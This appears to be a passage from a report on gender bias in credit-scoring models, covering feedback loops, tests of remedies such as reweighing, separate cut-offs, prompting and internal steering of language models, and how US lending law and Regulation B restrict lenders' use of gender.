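### Whether more complex models widen the gap

Lenders increasingly use machine-learning models that can find complicated patterns in a borrower's record, and these might pick up subtler proxies for gender than simple models could. *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring* (Bono, Croxson and Giles, 2021), the largest test of this for gender, found no such harm. It used the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from logistic regression, the traditional method, to ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models.

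The machine-learning models were more accurate overall. Bono and colleagues, researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, also compared accuracy and error rates across groups defined by gender, race, health and deprivation. The traditional method showed some differences between groups, and switching to machine learning neither widened nor removed them. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, reach a compatible conclusion from American mortgage data. Errors were uneven across groups in all four types of model they tested, and they link this unevenness to the data rather than to any one method.

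Results from a Southern European online lender point the other way, although they don't concern gender. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications, focusing on a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and social position. The group's rate of favourable decisions was 67% of everyone else's with logistic regression and 58% with a neural network, which predicted default more accurately.

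The neural network's lower ratio may reflect more accurate predictions rather than less fairness. A model with no information about the applicants would give them all the same estimate, so every group would have the same approval rate. As a model gets better at telling risky applicants from safe ones, its decisions follow the true default rates more closely, and any difference in those rates between groups shows up more in its approvals. Finding out whether that happened here would require comparing each model's estimates with each group's actual defaults. If women default less often than men, the same process could raise women's approval rate.

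The British results leave open whether machine learning overestimates women's risk, because a model can have similar error rates for women and men and still be poorly calibrated for one of them. The American platform provides a more direct test. Coots and colleagues trained a modern ensemble model on every variable the platform used, and its risk estimates for women were still slightly too high.

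## How biased outputs return as data

A model's mistakes about women can outlast the model, because its outputs help to produce the data that later models learn from. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), published on 20 October, lists this feedback among four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people, and states that it amplifies gender bias. Outputs can return as data in at least three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

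- A lender refuses applicants, who then build no repayment record.
- Developers train new models on text that older models wrote.
- People adopt a model's judgements and pass them on.

### Refused loans and missing records

Because of selective labels, a lender never learns that a woman it refused would have repaid. She also misses the chance to improve her credit file by repaying the loan, so she applies next time with the same thin file.

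Overcharging can also distort the records. Suppose the lender approves all borrowers with short credit files, 80% of them men, at the same price. Its risk estimate of 11.2% is 3.2 percentage points too high for the women. If half of the women find a cheaper loan elsewhere, women's share of the lender's records falls from 20% to 11%, and a model trained on the new records will estimate 11.6%. The error for women has grown to 3.6 points, which may drive more of them away. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) calls this kind of process disparity amplification. In this example, the error can't exceed the 4-point difference between women's and men's true risks.

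Approving more people seems the obvious way out, but it can backfire. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what one round of lending does to the borrowers' own credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rise is 50 points and the fall is 100:

expected change in score = 50 × chance of repaying − 100 × chance of default

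A loan then helps a borrower's score on average if the risk of default is below one in three. The lender's cut-off is usually stricter, because a default costs it much of the loan, while a repayment earns it only the interest. Borrowers between the two cut-offs would gain from a loan on average, but the lender would lose money on them.

The 100 women and 100 men from the fairness example in the first section show what can go wrong. Forty of the men had a 10% risk of default and 60 had a 60% risk. Each low-risk borrower gains 35 points on average and each high-risk borrower loses 40. The lender can keep its decisions about women as they were and satisfy a fairness rule by approving some high-risk men:

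| Lender's rule | High-risk men approved | Change in the average score of all 100 men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve only the low-risk band | 0 | +14 |
| Equal approval rates for women and men | 40 | −2 |
| Equal approval rates among those who would repay | 45 | −4 |

Both fairness rules leave the men worse off than before the lender made any loans. Without a rule, though, the women's average score rises by 28 points and the men's by only 14, so the gap between them widens. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score, so the harm of being refused appears in their model only as a growing gap.

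They proved that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither rule is always safer than the other. If the lender's cut-off is stricter than the borrowers', lending purely for profit never lowers the average. The rules are more likely to harm the group they are meant to help when it is a small part of the population. Experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, although the researchers had to assume how much each loan would change a score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that limits the probability of choosing a model with unfair long-term effects.

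In their main results, Liu and colleagues also assume that two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. That was not quite true of women and men on the American lending platform. They consider this error separately, and find that fairness rules are more likely to help a group whose scores the lender underestimates. The women with short files have a true risk of 8%, so each would gain 38 points on average from a loan, but a lender relying on the 11.2% estimate might refuse her. Lending too freely is a danger to people who really are likely to default, but much less so to women whose risk the model has overstated.

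### Model-written text in later training sets

For text, the arithmetic starts from the model that turned a 60% male share into 69% by favouring likely answers. Suppose developers add its output to the next training set, so that half of the set is the original text, still 60% male, and half is model output. If *s* is the male share in the current training set, then

male share in the next set = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

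| Training set | Half original text, half model output | Model output only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (all original) | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Third | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Fourth | 71.2% | 96.2% |
| Eventually | 75% | approaches 100% |

The mixed version settles at 75% because a model trained on those data writes about men 90% of the time, and the average of 60% and 90% is 75%. Readers would therefore see a larger imbalance than the training data contain. When the model trains only on model output, the odds of a man are squared in every round, with nothing to lower them.

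These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The example uses a temperature of 0.5. At 0.9, the share in the mixed version would settle at about 61%, and at 1 it would stay at 60%. If the temperature stayed at 0.5 but model output made up a quarter of each set instead of half, the share would settle at about 64%. The formula also holds only if every model fits its data perfectly, nobody filters or rebalances the text, and people keep writing as they did before.

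Taori and Hashimoto reached a similar conclusion about the first of these assumptions in *Data Feedback Loops*. They found that how much a bias grows is closely linked to whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. In the example, a model at a temperature of 1 meets that condition, but one that favours likely answers doesn't.

The loop can also shift the data towards women. A role that starts at 40% male would settle at 25%, so the loop increases an occupation's existing majority, whether male or female. If post-training made the model write about women 60% of the time, as it has done for some kinds of work, mixing in its output would bring the data to an even split.

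### Experiments with chains of models

Wyllie and colleagues tested feedback with chains of image models, each trained on the output of the one before. Some chains used classifiers, which label images, and others used image generators. On two sets of digit images, coloured to create artificial groups, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and their treatment of the groups became less equal.

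In CelebA, a set of face images, the groups were defined by gender. When each generator learned only from the previous one's images, the group that the researchers call minoritized fell to 0% of the generated faces in fewer than ten generations. In FairFace, which began with roughly equal numbers of women and men, the images deteriorated but the gender balance held. The formula above would predict this, since an even split stays even.

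Wyllie and colleagues call training only on the previous model's output a worst case. The deterioration was much slower when half of the data was real.

When researchers checked a classifier against labels from its predecessor, it looked almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair, even though the chain of classifiers had drifted from the original data. A lender that uses reject inference to predict how refused applicants would have repaid could be falsely reassured in the same way if it tested a new model on outcomes predicted by the old one.

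The newest experiment uses text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, and then on biographies it had written itself. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was still human. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples. The researchers kept training the same model in some runs and restarted each round from an earlier copy in others.

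They then asked the model to identify the profession in real biographies, and compared how often it was right for women and for men. The gap below is the squared difference between those two rates, averaged across professions. It was 13.2 before any training on synthetic text.

| How the model wrote | Model trained in each round | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued real openings | The same one | 20.4 | 19.4 |
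| Continued real openings | An earlier copy | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Followed three examples | The same one | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Followed three examples | An earlier copy | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap clearly grew in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it grew and then shrank, but the model in that setting was getting worse overall. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 42% to 25%, about the score expected from guessing.

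Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of deterioration appear. The first row supports this for the first round, when the gap rose to 15.8 and the exam score hardly moved. In later rounds the exam score dropped as well, to 32%. Their other measures of bias moved in different directions. In the same setting, a measure of gendered associations doubled, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over their counterparts fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

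The gap had already risen from 10.3 to 13.2 when the model trained on the human biographies, so synthetic text was not the only thing that widened it. The researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Developers who filter their data might also avoid the problem. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping enough human text prevented or reduced the general deterioration.

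### People who learn from a biased model

The third loop runs through people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first studied it with a task unrelated to gender. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that response 65% of the time.

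Fifty new participants then did the same task with the network's help. They gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their mind. Before working with the network, they had said "more sad" in 49.9% of cases. By the last block of trials, their first answer, given before they saw the network's, was "more sad" in 61.4% of cases.

When people learned from other people in the same way, the bias didn't grow. Part of the difference came from whether participants believed the answers were from a person or an AI. Those who believed the network was another person ended at 55.3%, and those who believed another person's answers came from an AI ended at 54.6%.

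Glickman and Sharot also tested why the network had amplified the bias. When they trained it on almost entirely correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", its output had the same 3-point lean. When they trained it on random answers with that lean, its output was "sad" every time, much as the model in the earlier example made every bank manager a man.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed sets of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each and chose again. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. The published figures imply that women's share fell from 46.3% to 41.6%, mostly because participants chose Asian women less often. In a control group that saw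 abstract patterns instead, women's share rose slightly.

This is good evidence that a real product's output can change what people say about women and finance. A follow-up by the same researchers gave similar results. But participants answered soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot don't know whether the effect lasts. Some participants may also have taken the pictures as a hint about the answer without changing what they believed.

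Later publications argue more broadly that people absorb habits from language models. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that such habits spread to people's dealings with one another. An article in Communications of the ACM describes chatbot phrases such as "sounds good" turning up more often in conversation. However, picking up a phrase is very different from picking up a view of women.

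Professionals don't seem to simply accept the information they are shown. Loan officers in Egypt kept favouring men despite a neutral chatbot's advice, and biased officers in Chile did the same despite official statistics. However, neither experiment tested a biased model.

The loop can also work in women's favour. In a task about moving dots, Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced the errors in their own judgements from 15.0 points to 13.5. An accurate credit-risk model might similarly improve a loan officer's judgement of women.

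### Evidence from systems in use

So far, the direct evidence that feedback amplifies gender bias comes from simulations and laboratory studies. In its executive summary, the Gender Equity Policy Institute highlights findings about deployed systems, but these show bias at one point in time. One is that an American fintech lender overestimated women's risk and profited from it, a description that matches the platform Coots and colleagues studied. Another is that women were rearrested less often than men with the same score on two criminal-justice tools. Both are evidence of miscalibration, but neither compares successive versions of a system, so they can't show that feedback made the miscalibration worse. *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, also describes a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle", as part of a theoretical framework for AI's effects on work.

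Data from real lenders provide evidence for some steps in this process. Loans that Monedo approved at random in Spain showed that records of accepted applicants can badly misrepresent everyone else. In the Taiwanese credit-card data, a bank's earlier decision about a customer's credit limit became an input to the next risk estimate. But we lack evidence that the error for women grows as one model replaces another.

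To find out how a lender's biased decisions affect its later models, a researcher would need several generations of the lender's model and the repayments of women and men under each. Ideally, the lender would also have approved some applicants at random, so that some records weren't shaped by its earlier models. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Even with good data, it would be hard to interpret, because the mix of loan applicants also changes with the economy and with who chooses to apply, as *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Liu and colleagues think that over long periods these changes could outweigh the effect of the lender's decisions.

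Language models show no sign of a runaway bias against women in lending. Most recent models rate a woman slightly above an otherwise identical man, even though model-written text has been spreading on the web. This is only weak evidence about feedback, because developers change so much else between models. But if loan officers or later models learned from these ratings, any preference that grew would likely be for women.

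## Tests of remedies

A lender that finds a gender gap can change the records a model learns from, the inputs it receives, how it is trained, or the cut-off applied to its scores. With a language model, the lender can also change the prompt or edit the model's internal calculations. Each remedy equalises something between women and men. The choice of what to equalise matters because some remedies would raise the estimated risk of women who are safer borrowers than men.

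### Reweighing the records

Reweighing makes some past loans count for more than others during training. The weight of each loan depends on the borrower's group and on whether the borrower defaulted:

weight = (share of borrowers in the group × share of loans with that outcome) ÷ share of loans with both

Here are the weights for the 100 women and 100 men in the fairness example:

| | Loans | Weight | Weighted loans |
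| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women who default | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Women who repay | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |
| Men who default | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men who repay | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |

After weighting, 30% of each group default, so gender no longer predicts default in the records. The lender doesn't have to alter or delete any records.

Alcarva tested reweighing on the 20,000 applications to a Southern European online lender. The marginalised group was defined by surname and neighbourhood, as a stand-in for ethnicity and social position, not by gender. With logistic regression, reweighing raised the group's approval rate from 67% to 85% of everyone else's and roughly halved the gap in approvals among people who would repay, while the AUC fell only from 0.734 to 0.723. The gender gap was small even before reweighing, with a ratio of 1.07.

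The published figures are also inconsistent. Before reweighing, the approval rates differed by 5.7 percentage points and had a ratio of 0.67, which implies rates of about 12% and 17%. But about 85% of the applicants repaid, so a model that approved so few could classify at most about a third of applicants correctly, yet Alcarva reports an accuracy of 78.5%. Reweighing may well have led to an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

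Reweighing by gender could hurt women. In the short-file example, it would give both groups a default rate of 11.2%. A model trained on those records would make the same error about women as the gender-blind model, even if gender were one of its inputs. Reweighing makes more sense when the label reflects prejudice, for example when a model learns from the approvals of loan officers who favoured men.

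### Giving the model gender

The opposite approach is to let the model use gender. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated three legal regimes with a large public dataset from a global fintech lender that makes non-mortgage loans. In the first, the lender could collect applicants' gender and use it in the model. In the second, it could collect gender but not use it as an input. In the third, it could not collect gender.

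Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. The missing variable caused the harm in traditional statistical models, as in the short-file example. In machine-learning models, the harm came from the training process, because the developers' procedure built and selected different variables when gender was left out.

Kelley and colleagues also tested ways to use gender during development without giving it to the finished model. They rebalanced the numbers of women and men in the training data by dropping or repeating some records, and they took gender into account when choosing the model's settings. All of these methods reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. Estimating each applicant's gender from other data and using the estimate reduced discrimination further and slightly raised profit.

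This agrees with the reconstruction by Coots and colleagues, in which adding estimated gender and race removed the error in women's predicted risk. But both are simulations and can't show how borrowers would respond to different offers. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* points out that a lender that keeps gender out of its model still needs gender data to find out whether the model is biased.

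Caire and Fernandez Vidal report that AB Bank Zambia included gender among the 14 characteristics in its first scorecard for small business loans in 2019. Women received extra points, worth about 5% of the maximum score. In the preceding years, 5% of women's loans and 7% of men's had gone bad. Among the more than 16,500 loans that the bank then made with the scorecard, the rate was 3.5% for both women and men, and women's share of loans rose from 57% to 60%.

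The equal rates suggest that the extra points were about right, but they don't prove it, because the bank introduced the points together with the rest of the scorecard and sent many riskier applicants to a longer manual review. No comparison group had the same scorecard without the points for women.

### Changing the training objective

A developer can also penalise a model for revealing an applicant's group. In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains one model to predict default and a second to predict the applicant's group from the first model's internal calculations. Training rewards the first model for predicting default accurately and penalises it when the second model predicts the group correctly. The developer chooses the size of the penalty.

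Alcarva applied this to a model based on decision trees. The marginalised group's approval rate reached 84% of everyone else's. The model's AUC was 0.765, compared with more than 0.78 for similar models without the remedy.

For gender, this method has the same weakness as reweighing. It also removes the small benefit that women get from proxies such as part-time work in the earlier example.

### Separate cut-offs for women and men

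A lender can keep its model unchanged and apply different cut-offs to women and men. Caire and Fernandez Vidal tested this on 15,138 instalment loans for shop purchases from TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa. The bank's model didn't use gender. Of the loans it approved, 7% went bad (6.4% of women's and 8.1% of men's).

The researchers asked how the bank could have reduced the overall rate to 5% by refusing some of these borrowers. They compared a single cut-off with separate cut-offs for women and men that brought each group's rate to 5%. They also built models that used gender as an input, and separate models for women and men.

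| Method | Women approved | Men approved | Women's loans gone bad | Men's loans gone bad | Approvals per 1,000 borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender-blind model, one cut-off | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 787 |
| Gender-blind model, separate cut-offs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 821 |
| Gender-aware model, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 816 |
| Separate models and cut-offs | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 832 |

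The last column is calculated from the approval rates and the share of women among the borrowers. Caire and Fernandez Vidal give slightly higher totals for the three gender-based methods (828, 819 and 839), but these don't quite match their percentages.

Separate cut-offs would therefore have allowed about 4% more loans at the same overall rate of bad loans. The approval rate would have risen by about ten percentage points for women and fallen by about ten for men. TymeBank never put any of this into practice.

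The test covers only loans the bank had already approved, which is enough to study a stricter policy. A test of looser cut-offs would face the selective labels problem.

Equal rates of bad loans are also the wrong target if the aim is to hold women and men to the same standard. In Caire and Fernandez Vidal's invented example, a lender wants no more than 4% of loans to either sex to go bad, so it approves women who score above 20 and men who score above 60. The lowest-scoring group of women it approves has a bad rate of 8%, higher than the 6% rate of the highest-scoring group of men it refuses.

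This is the problem of inframarginality again. To make as many loans as possible within its limit on bad loans, the lender should lend to those men before it lends to those women. It would need to set the cut-offs so that the last woman and the last man approved carry the same risk. TymeBank's women had lower bad rates than men in four of its five risk bands, by 0.9 to 1.8 points, which would justify some adjustment in women's favour, but perhaps a smaller one than the table implies.

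Another method, reject-option adjustment, reassigns some cases only within a band of scores around the cut-off to reduce the gap between groups. When Alcarva used it with a neural network, the marginalised group's approval rate rose from 58% to 81% of everyone else's. A bank can do this without retraining its model, but two applicants with the same borderline score may then get different decisions because of their group.

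### Telling a language model to avoid bias

The prompt is the easiest thing for users of a language model to change. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt changes as a remedy for racial bias. The researchers took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, pairing a Black or white applicant with one of three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

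In some tests, researchers put the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In others, they told the model to comply with fair-lending law.

| | Original prompt | "Use no bias" | Comply with the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants' approval rate minus white applicants' (percentage points) | −8.5 | about 0 | about −2.5 |
| Black applicants' interest rate minus white applicants' (percentage points) | +0.35 | +0.14 | about +0.25 |

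The simple instruction eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60%. White applicants' average rate also fell, by 0.11 points. A lender would have to allow for this, because lower rates mean less income to cover the same defaults. The instruction also slightly weakened the effect of credit scores on interest rates.

An instruction that reduces racial bias may not reduce bias against other groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the instruction made no significant difference to the model's treatment of older applicants, who were offered higher rates than younger ones. The original prompt produced no significant gender gap, and the instruction didn't create one.

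Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, argue that changing the prompt is not enough to remove bias. They gave five open models simulated mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race or in a university that suggested it. Every model charged Black applicants more on average when the prompt stated race and gave full financial details. The researchers also found signs of race in the models' hidden states, and they worry that a better prompt would only mask the bias.

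Cook and Kazinnik never tested an instruction to avoid bias, so their results don't contradict those of Bowen and colleagues. Some of their results show how strongly a prompt can affect a model's decisions. They gave Mistral v0.3, a small open model, only an applicant's credit score and race, and varied the race of the loan officer it was told to play. As a white officer, it charged Black applicants 0.31 percentage points more than white ones. As a Black officer, it charged them 0.37 points less. Changing one word in the prompt reversed the gap, so a prompt intended to remove a bias could plausibly reverse it too.

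In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias instructions which worked in simple hiring tests failed once the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. A lender that tests an instruction on a short, artificial loan file could likewise overestimate how well it works on real ones.

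### Editing the model's internal calculations

As an alternative to prompting, Cook and Kazinnik tested a form of steering. They derived a direction for race from pairs of sentences about loans that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". While the model assessed one of the two groups, they added a multiple of this direction to its hidden states. They tried multiples from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that left the smallest gap.

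| Model (race stated, full financial details) | Average gap in interest rates before (percentage points) | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.324 | 0.095 |
| Command R | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Command R+ | 0.176 | 0.120 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.140 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065 | 0.061 |

These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so differences favouring Black applicants don't cancel out those favouring white applicants. Across all the tests, the edit reduced the gap by about a third on average and by 72% at best, but it never removed every difference. In one test with Mistral, the average gap fell from 0.293 to 0.161 points, but the number of applicants affected rose from 58 to 72 out of 197.

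Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength of each edit using the same 197 applications on which they measured its success, so the edits would probably work less well on new applications. They also say that the method doesn't impair the model's overall performance, but they report only the gap between the groups, not whether the edited model still tells good borrowers from bad ones.

The edit also applies to only one group, so a lender would need to know each applicant's race or gender to use it. It can close a gap either by raising one group's rates or by lowering the other's. In one of their tests, Mistral had given Black applicants with low credit scores higher interest rates than white ones, and the edit closed the gap by raising the white applicants' rates. Bowen and colleagues' instruction had lowered rates for both groups. The size of the gap alone would not show this difference.

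Karvonen and Marks tested an edit to the models' hidden states that does not require knowing each person's group. They found the directions that correspond to race and gender, and set the model's position along each to the same neutral value for every candidate. In the realistic hiring prompts where instructions had failed, this reduced differences in interview rates to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all. The models largely kept their performance on other tasks.

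That is the strongest result described here for any language-model remedy, and it covers gender as well as race. But it comes from hiring, and a lender could apply the remedy only to a model whose hidden states it can change. Customers of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra usually can't change them. An edit is also unnecessary if the model's decisions already treat the groups alike, as in the mortgage test by Tripathy and Buckmann.

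### When a remedy favours women too much

Most recent language models already rate a woman slightly above an otherwise identical man, so a remedy designed to help women could increase a bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found signs of this in hiring. They gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 120 real résumés under women's and men's names, or under neutral names followed by pronouns. Before any remedy, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Most of them also recommended slightly lower pay for women.

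The researchers tried prompting the models to explain their answers and, separately, instructing them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging all candidates fairly and without bias. Neither change reliably reduced the gender gaps. Asking for explanations also made the models 15–40% less likely to hire anyone, a side effect that would matter a great deal to a lender.

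In tests that used women's and men's names, the diversity statement made the gender difference in hiring more statistically significant in five of six models. In GPT-3.5, for example, the *p*-value fell from 0.01 to less than one in a billion billion. A *p*-value doesn't measure the size or direction of a gap, but because each test used about the same number of answers, a large drop indicates a stronger link between gender and hiring. With one of the remedy prompts, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man.

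The remedies worked best for pay, where the models had favoured men. This would happen if the remedies pushed every answer towards women, narrowing the gap in pay and widening the gap in hiring. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems to test for bias. Their wording also mentioned diversity, while Bowen and colleagues asked only for a decision without bias and found no new gender gap. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain the different results.

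Even a small change in scores can matter in lending. Suppose a model rates women half a point above men, and a remedy widens the gap by another point. If 4% of applicants score at each point near the cut-off, women's advantage in approval rates rises from about 2 percentage points to 6.

A lender can test a remedy by running the same paired audit before and after applying it. It should record the direction of the gap as well as its size, because otherwise a change from 2 points in men's favour to 2 points in women's favour would look like no change. If the decisions for the woman and the man differ in 6% of pairs, the lender needs about 9,400 pairs with each version of the prompt to reliably detect a one-point change in the approval gap, and about 2,350 to detect a two-point change. It should use its real prompt and realistic files, and repeat the audit whenever it changes the model.

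But a preference for women might not be an error. In the short-file example, a model that rated women slightly higher would be more accurate than one that rated both groups equally.

Only repayments can show whether a remedy has corrected the model's overestimate of women's risk or gone too far. The lender can compare women and men who received similar ratings just above the cut-off. If the women default more often, the remedy has gone too far, and if they default less often, the model still overestimates their risk. Reliably telling a default rate of 8% from one of 12% takes nearly 900 women and 900 men with similar ratings, and the lender must wait to see whether they repay.

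## What the law lets lenders do

Federal law generally bars American lenders from asking personal-loan borrowers their gender, which makes it hard to compare women's and men's repayments. If a lender learned by other means that its model overestimated women's risk, the law would also bar the most direct correction, which is to give the model each applicant's gender. The law is meant to stop lenders from using gender against women, but it can therefore also leave in place an error that costs women money.

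The law's strictness depends on how a lender uses information about gender. A lender could use it to decide on applications, to train a model that won't receive it later, or only to test a finished model. Lawmakers have been strictest about decisions and more lenient about testing, and have left the rules for training largely unclear.

### Gender in an American lending decision

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade discrimination by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants, but prohibits it from using any other protected characteristic.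 The exception for age is in the Act itself, so Congress accepted that accuracy could justify using age but not sex.

Commercial lenders used to be able to run a special credit programme for a group, such as women, whose members would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms under the lender's usual standards. The 2026 rule forbids for-profit lenders from using sex, race, colour or national origin to decide who is eligible for such a programme.

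A language model complicates the ban because it can infer gender from a first name in the loan file, even if the form never asks for gender. Most recent models rate a woman slightly higher than an otherwise identical man, and the Act protects men too. It is unclear whether a court would treat an unintended preference as disparate treatment. A lender would presumably be in a weaker position if it found the preference in an audit and kept using the model. The lender could remove the names, but the model would then have the usual drawback of gender-blind models.

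### Asking, guessing and testing

Outside mortgages, a lender generally may not ask an applicant's sex. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, it may offer titles such as Ms. or Mr. if the form makes clear that choosing one is optional. It may not ask about birth control or plans to have children. For a home loan, however, the lender must ask the applicant's sex so that regulators can monitor its decisions.

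The general ban has an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, created the exception in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) and kept the ban for other loans. The lender must tell applicants that they needn't answer, that it is monitoring its compliance, and that it may not discriminate based on their answers. It can't use the answers to judge creditworthiness.

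The results of a voluntary self-test are privileged, which limits their use against the lender in court. But under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the privilege depends on the lender taking corrective action. It also doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, according to BankersOnline, a trade publication. A lender that guessed gender from first names and compared repayments, much as the fintech profit audit did, could therefore produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

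Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep making such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB said this guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and declined to give it, but did not prohibit the practice.

Regulation B restricts the variables in a scoring system and the information a lender considers when it evaluates an applicant, but neither restriction clearly covers the use of gender in training a model. Kelley and colleagues reduced discrimination in their simulation by using gender only during development, for example to rebalance the records. A lender that did this could argue that its finished model never considers anyone's gender. But the revised rule still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chose variables to raise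 women's scores might therefore need to show that it was correcting an error, which would require repayment data by gender.

Small-business lenders were due to report more data of this kind, but in May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices and reasons for denial from what they must report, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Without prices, the reports can't show whether women who own businesses pay more than their risk justifies.

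### The end of the federal effects test

A disparate-impact claim offered another possible route, because it doesn't require proof that the lender meant to discriminate. Regulation B called this the effects test. A claim went through three steps:

1. The borrower identified a specific practice and showed that it disproportionately harmed a protected group.
2. The lender had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need.
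3. The practice could still be unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by less harmful means.

Coots and colleagues point out that creditworthiness is the only business need that courts have accepted as a justification for unequal lending outcomes. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a lender's argument based on "market forces".

Women whose risk a model overestimated would still have had trouble with such a claim. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, women and men paid almost the same average interest rate, so a borrower would have had to persuade the court to compare prices at equal risk. At the third step, she could not have relied on the obvious alternative, a gender-aware model, because using one is disparate treatment. She would have needed another alternative, such as a model with better information about past repayments.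 Coots and colleagues expect the same legal principles to apply to algorithmic pricing, but no court had tested that.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed abolishing the effects test, and it adopted the change as proposed on April 22, 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

The dispute is mainly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, and the CFPB argues that this phrase doesn't refer to consequences. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied heavily on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which do refer to an action's consequences. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also pointed out that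 punitive damages under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that a committee report can't supply words missing from the statute, and that the damages clause may refer to degrees of intent.

Critics argued that the effects test matters most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that the test burdens AI developers and could hold back models that would extend credit to more people. It also worried that fear of liability leads lenders to take protected characteristics into account. The critics have a point about the error discussed here, since a model can overestimate women's risk without anyone intending it. But the effects test might not have corrected that error either.

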